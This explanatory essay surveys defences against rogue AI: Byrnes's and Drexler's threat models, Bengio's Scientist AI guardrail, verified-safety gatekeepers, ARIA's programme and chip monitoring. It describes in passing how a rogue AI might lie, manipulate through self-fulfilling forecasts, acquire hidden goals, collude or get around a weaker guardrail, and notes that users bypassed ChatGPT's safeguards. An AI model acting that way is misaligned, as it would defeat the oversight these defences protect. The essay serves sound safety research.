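On one reading, these tools only appear to have a bounded task. People who lose from a policy have a reason to look for responses that its designers did not account for. If a government taxes wages, company owners will pay themselves dividends, and if it taxes those too, they may lobby for an exemption. The limits of the task are therefore part of the political contest, and an AI that treats them as fixed will be reliable only until someone finds it worthwhile to get around them. The city transit planner has the same problem.

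The other reading is that governing contains many bounded sub-tasks, and a tool can be useful for one of them without modelling the rest. Officials already use arithmetic to forecast revenue, although arithmetic can't predict tax avoidance. Other bounded sub-tasks include comparing thousands of tax schedules under stated assumptions, drafting a statement for five people to criticise, and checking measurements under a treaty.

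The second reading fits the experiments better, provided people can see the results and revise the policy before much harm is done. In the $50,000 example, the tax office would notice next year that hundreds of people had reported incomes just below the line. It could then replace the flat charge with one that rises by 10 cents for every dollar above $50,000, up to $2,000. Nobody would then gain by turning down a pay rise. But a person on $51,000 would pay only $100, so the government would have to find most of its $2 million elsewhere. If somebody had put both charges on its list, an AI Economist could compare them and estimate how much people would work under each, but a person would still have to decide who should pay the difference.

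## Guardrails, gatekeepers and chip monitoring against rogue AI

A government may have no chance to correct a mistake in its defence against a rogue AI, an AI that pursues its own goals outside anyone's control. The argument against domain confinement is strongest here, because a rogue AI might plan better than the people defending against it and combine biology, hacking and persuasion in a single attack. Researchers have proposed three defences that don't depend on outwitting such an AI. A guardrail blocks an AI's harmful actions before they happen, a gatekeeper lets an AI act only with a mathematical guarantee, and inspectors monitor the chips needed to build advanced AI.

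### Why a friendly AI might still lose

One plan is for careful developers to build a friendly AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can) and use it to stop dangerous ones. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that even powerful friendly AGIs would fail in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the friendly AGIs enough, and the defenders may lack resources. The defenders may also have to prevent dangerous AGIs from coming into existence, which is harder than surviving one attack.

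A pandemic illustrates the first two problems. One engineered virus could start a pandemic that might take billions of vaccine doses to end. A friendly AGI might want to prevent this by inspecting every biology laboratory in the world, but few governments would let it. Max Ra, a reader of another of Byrnes's posts, quotes a list of further advantages for the attacker: an out-of-control AGI can steal, lie and cause blackouts, and it doesn't need to get different groups of people to agree.

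Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or more resilient societies would solve these problems. He sees three measures that might:

- preventing everyone from building AGI, by force if necessary
- letting friendly AGIs defend the world even though people could no longer correct them
- building an enormous defence system after an AGI has already caused a catastrophe

He thinks all three are unlikely, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AGI aggressively and partly because an imperfect version of any of them could be disastrous.

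Byrnes's argument goes further than the argument against domain confinement, because his friendly AGIs can reason about every field and still lose. Most of the reasons he gives for this concern trust, law and resources, and more knowledge wouldn't remove them. A narrow tool may be easier to trust, since a power company might install a program that only checks proofs but refuse to give an AGI control of its network.

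### Drexler's case for many bounded services

Drexler is more hopeful about defence. He expects developers to build many AI services, each with a bounded task and resources, before anyone builds a single agent that can do everything. These could include security services, so a rogue agent might appear in a world that already had very capable defences and far more resources than the agent. For example, one service could look for unfamiliar viruses in sewage, another could design vaccines and a third could repair software, while people decided how to use the results.

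Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that such services might reduce the risk from rogue AIs but worries that malicious people could use them too. A service that can weaken a virus for a vaccine probably also contains a good deal of information about strengthening one.

Drexler and Byrnes disagree partly about timing. Bounded services help only if people install them before the rogue AI acts, and a service confined to virology can't persuade a city to test its sewage. The services may also need broad knowledge. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's update to account for language models, still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. But a service that runs on a language model uses a model trained on text about almost every subject, so only the service's actions are bounded.

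A later post, *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, finds that attackers and defenders each have advantages. Attackers, unlike defenders, don't have to obey the law, and an attacker who wins in any one domain sufficient for a takeover can also break the defences in all the others. The post recommends several imperfect layers of defence, so that one layer can stop what another misses, but concludes that the balance remains uncertain.

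Suppose ten domains each have three layers of defence, and each layer independently stops 90% of attacks. An attack on one domain then succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average. A rogue AI that attacks every domain once has about a 1% chance of succeeding somewhere, and after 100 such rounds the chance is 63%. A fourth such layer in every domain would cut that to about 10%, so defenders can bring the risk back down if they have the time and money to add layers faster than attackers multiply.

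The same uncertainty affects the case for a pivotal act. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* observes that Yudkowsky's fears about nanotechnology justify striking first only if attack is easier than defence. If people could build nanomachines that reliably destroyed hostile ones, they would have at least as much reason to build those as to strike first.

### How the Scientist AI guardrail works

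Guardrails are for AIs that people still control. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts events but has no goals. One use would be to check another AI's proposed actions. The paper's lead author is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build the system. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

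Suppose an AI that runs a bank's computers notices an intruder and proposes to disconnect every branch for an hour. The bank has told it not to harm customers. The guardrail would work in three steps:

1. It considers plausible interpretations of the instruction. One might count anybody who can't withdraw cash, and another might count only lasting losses.
2. It estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them.
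3. If the probability is above a threshold, it blocks the action.

Under the first interpretation, a violation is almost certain, so the guardrail keeps the branches connected, which gives the intruder more time. Caution about ambiguous instructions is sensible when an AI proposes something unusual on an ordinary day, but it can do harm during an attack.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the guardrail that compares the odds of harm from acting with the odds of harm from doing nothing. The odds are the chance that harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The table shows how this might differ from a fixed 5% limit if the guardrail blocks any action that more than doubles the odds of harm.

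| Proposed action | Chance of harm if the AI does nothing | Chance of harm if it acts | Change in odds | Fixed limit of 5% | Comparison with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine software update | 1% | 3% | About 3 times higher | Allows | Blocks |
| Disconnection during an attack | 50% | 20% | 4 times lower | Blocks | Allows |

The comparison suits a defender much better, because almost everything she can do during an attack carries a high risk. But it also requires the guardrail to predict what the attacker will do if nobody stops him.

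### Why the predictor should have no hidden goals

A guardrail is useless if it misrepresents the risks. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI may acquire goals nobody gave it because developers currently train models to imitate people, who have goals, and then reward the models for answers that people like.

The first proposed remedy is to separate claims from facts. If a newspaper says a bank is safe, the training data records that the newspaper made the claim, and the predictor treats the bank's safety as a separate unknown. It can then explain why someone might make the claim, including the possibility that they are lying, without learning to imitate them. The second remedy is "consequence invariance", under which training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers, so it has no direct incentive to learn manipulation.

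Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

All possible predictors are sorted into groups with similar training errors. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers. Suppose a disaster requires 40 particular mistakes, and a randomly chosen predictor has an independent 50% chance of making each. Only about one predictor in a trillion would make them all. Even if training made such predictors a million times more common, the chance of getting one would be about one in a million.

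The calculation depends on the mistakes being independent, but one false belief about a chemical could cause all 40 without any hidden goal. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes from their guarantee, along with human misuse and questions an adversary has designed to mislead the predictor. They also measure safety against what the training data supports, so an honest predictor could approve an attack if nothing in its data shows that it is dangerous. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions experiments that could test them.

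These exclusions matter a great deal against a rogue AI, which would have strong reason to ask misleading questions. *AI Safety* (2026) discusses an AI that proposes to install a software patch. The paper treats the Scientist AI's forecast of the consequences as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

### Broad knowledge and narrow aims

The Scientist AI is not confined to one domain. The 2025 proposal describes it as non-agentic "not because it lacks general intelligence" but because it has no goals and can do little except answer questions. LawZero similarly argues that understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" can be separated from any preference about what happens. The proposal also requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or that AI could easily get around it.

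So the designers accept that a defender has to reason about any field, and they rely on limits on the system's aims and actions to make it safe. The Scientist AI is supposed to understand deception thoroughly but have no reason to deceive. Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie is almost the opposite, because it is allowed to act on the world but knows very little about minds.

According to the 2025 proposal, developers could use a broad Scientist AI to train smaller ones that each know only one branch of science, which would be enough for most scientific research. The proposal also warns that several narrow AIs with goals might still collude.

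A predictor can also affect the world just by answering. Suppose savers ignore a forecast that their bank has less than a 20% chance of failing, but all withdraw their money if the forecast is higher. The bank then fails 5% of the time after a low forecast and 90% of the time after a high one. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which to publish. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) warns that a predictor scored on what actually happens could in principle choose whichever self-fulfilling answer suits it.

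Bengio and colleagues would have separate code choose between such answers using written rules that people can audit. The 2025 proposal suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* points out that people consult a predictor because they want its answer to influence them. It works with sets of answers instead of picking one.

A guardrail's greatest limitation is that it checks only the AIs whose owners install it. A criminal who runs a dangerous AI on his own computers won't submit its plans for approval. According to the 2025 proposal, humanity may need a safe superintelligence with goals to defend itself against a rogue one, and the Scientist AI might help researchers find out whether anybody can build it safely. The proposal thus returns to a plan that Byrnes thinks would often fail.

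### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers provide a mathematical guarantee for a powerful AI before they use it. The guarantee combines a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI stays within that specification.

An electricity grid gives a small example. Suppose the grid should run at 50 hertz, and x is how far it is from that figure. Every second, a controller removes 20% of the deviation, and customers switching appliances on and off add or remove at most 0.1 hertz. The world model is

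next x = 0.8x + d, with d between −0.1 and 0.1.

The specification requires x to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. If x is within these limits now, then 0.8x is between −0.4 and 0.4, and adding d keeps the result between −0.5 and 0.5. So if the grid starts within the limits, it stays within them forever. A verifier can check this proof without any information about electricity or customers.

The proof fails if somebody hijacks a million electric heaters and switches them all on at once. The limit of 0.1 hertz was an assumption about customers' behavior that held only because they had no reason to act together.

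Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't establish that a powerful AI is safe. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The researchers compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

They also discuss a self-driving car that completes a million miles without needing its human driver to intervene. This suggests a failure rate below one per million miles, though a car with exactly that rate would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. Being 95% confident that the rate is below one per million would require about three million miles without a failure. Even then, the estimate might stop being valid if other drivers got used to self-driving cars and drove more aggressively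 around them.

### What a car has to assume about pedestrians

A proof can avoid the limits of testing, but it also needs an assumption about people. A car travelling at v metres per second that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop. It is guaranteed to stop within 5 metres only if v² is at most 50, which means a speed below about 7 m/s.

| Shortest distance at which anyone steps out | Highest speed with a guaranteed stop |
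|---|---|
| 20 metres | 14 m/s (51 km/h) |
| 5 metres | 7 m/s (25 km/h) |
| 1 metre | 3 m/s (11 km/h) |
| 0 metres | 0 |

These figures assume that the brakes work instantly. With a delay of half a second, the limit for 5 metres falls to 5 m/s, because the car travels 2.5 metres before it starts to brake and another 2.5 while braking.

In the last row, people may do anything, including stepping directly in front of the bumper, so the only safe speed is zero and the car is useless. Similarly, someone could respond to even the most harmless email from an AI by doing something terrible, so if a guarantee has to cover every possible response, the AI can't send any emails.

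A useful guarantee therefore needs a model of human behavior, but that model can be a single number. Traffic engineers could measure how close pedestrians usually are to a car when they step into the road, and the car's software would not need a theory of why they cross. A domain-confined AI can work well with such a number as long as it stays accurate.

An assumption about how people will behave is safer if it rests on a physical limit, such as the fact that nobody can run at 20 metres per second, than if it rests on a habit. People can break habits on purpose, and teenagers may enjoy jumping out in front of a car that they know will stop. Engineers can also change the physical limits. For example, a fence beside a railway lets trains run at speeds from which they could never stop in time, although somebody then has to check the fence for holes.

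*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI should keep refining its world model as it works and build a version that a verifier can analyse. The AI could then detect and correct behaviour that departs from its specification. This might work well for drivers who gradually become more aggressive, but it is less useful against a rogue AI that behaves normally until its only attack.

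### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson is sceptical that guarantees like these will protect anyone from serious AI threats soon. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he argues that a proof is about symbols, not the world. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail because of its own bugs. This did not rule out problems with the parachute or the weather. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

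Dickson's second objection is that the most serious threats are too complicated to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless might require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Dickson's third objection is that even a perfect simulation needs data on the state of the body when the virus arrives. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. He also expects that AI able to remove these obstacles would arrive too late to help.

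A commenter on the post says Dickson attacks a much more ambitious proposal than the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues don't need to simulate a body to build a DNA synthesiser that provably rejects orders for certain pathogens. The machine could compare each order with a list of them. This answers the objection for smallpox, but not for a virus that a rogue AI has just invented, which wouldn't be on the list.

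Steve Omohundro, whose work with Max Tegmark was one of Dickson's targets, replied that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify every possible system. He expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, which it now does. This progress has made software proofs much easier to produce, but it doesn't answer Dickson's first three objections. A better prover can't supply a missing fact about the human immune system. Another commenter, who is enthusiastic about code that comes with its own proof, still called the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

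*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk, supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this can't replace work on AI safety and that verified tools can't compete with generally capable AI. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that the limits are fundamental, because it is computationally intractable for an AI to check the meaning of its own output, even in simplified versions of the problem. Tegmark has answered with a small success in *Provably Safe AI*. His team automatically extracted a method of addition from a neural network, rewrote it as an ordinary program, and proved that it correctly adds any numbers. He thinks the law should ban any AGI that lacks at least a numerical limit on its risk, just as it bans the sale of drugs whose makers can't supply one.

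Dickson's objections probably hold against guarantees that an AI will never harm anybody. They are much weaker against guarantees about a firewall or a lock, which engineers can design to make a proof easier.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The British government's research agency ARIA has been trying to turn these ideas into working tools. Dalrymple designed its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper that checks those guarantees.

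ARIA has since abandoned a large part of the plan. It had intended to pay a team, chosen by competition, to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, and he thought ARIA would more likely than not select none of the applicants. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed.

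Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also writes that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time, so the programme, which ends in late 2027, will concentrate on making society more resilient.

It has started with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once used dedicated wires but now often communicate over the internet. The firewall would not need a model of the attacker, but its proof would still depend on assumptions about the hardware and about which messages are permitted.

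Like Tolmach and Klaus, Ammann expects people's work to shift from proofs to specifications and assumptions. The programme is developing software that looks for hidden assumptions and unusual cases, along with monitors that warn when the real world stops matching the model. It is also studying how the people affected by a system could decide together which risks to accept.

The programme's history supports a division between bounded and open-ended work. The mathematical part has become easier than its founders expected, but the gatekeeper has met difficulties because it depends on governments and companies agreeing to use it, which no proof can ensure.

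### Monitoring AI chips

Chip monitoring is meant to prevent a rogue AI from being created, so nobody would have to predict what it might do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition of countries locate existing AI chips, gather them in known places and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing AIs or training new ones. The agreement would limit the total number of calculations in a training run, and small runs would need neither approval nor monitoring.

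Chip monitoring is feasible because training an advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Suppose a dangerous AI needs 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip can do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones per second. A data centre with 100,000 chips would finish in about a month. Someone hiding 1,000 chips from inspectors would need about eight years.

The monitoring requires knowledge of chips, factories and computer workloads, but hardly any psychology. It applies equally to brilliant and mediocre AI researchers, since neither can train a large model without hardware. A narrow program could do much of the monitoring, perhaps by learning to tell training from ordinary operation by electricity use. Knowing where the chips are might also help people shut down a rogue AI that already existed, because it would need chips to run on.

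People would still have to create and enforce the agreement. *An International Agreement* suggests export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that refuse to join. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which an American company develops an AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments agree to inspections that apply mostly to the United States. The inspectors do technical work, but the agreement exists only because each government judged what the other would do.

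Byrnes doubts that global coordination would be enough, but it has some support. In October 2026, Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026). Their open letter also asked for AI security breaches to be made public.

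A limit on chips also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If every year researchers halve the number of calculations needed, after five years the person with 1,000 hidden chips can train the same AI in three months. The proposed agreement therefore restricts research into algorithms as well. Enforcing this is much harder than counting chips, because a better algorithm may start as one person's idea. Inspectors would have to find out what scientists are working on and whether they are telling the truth about it.
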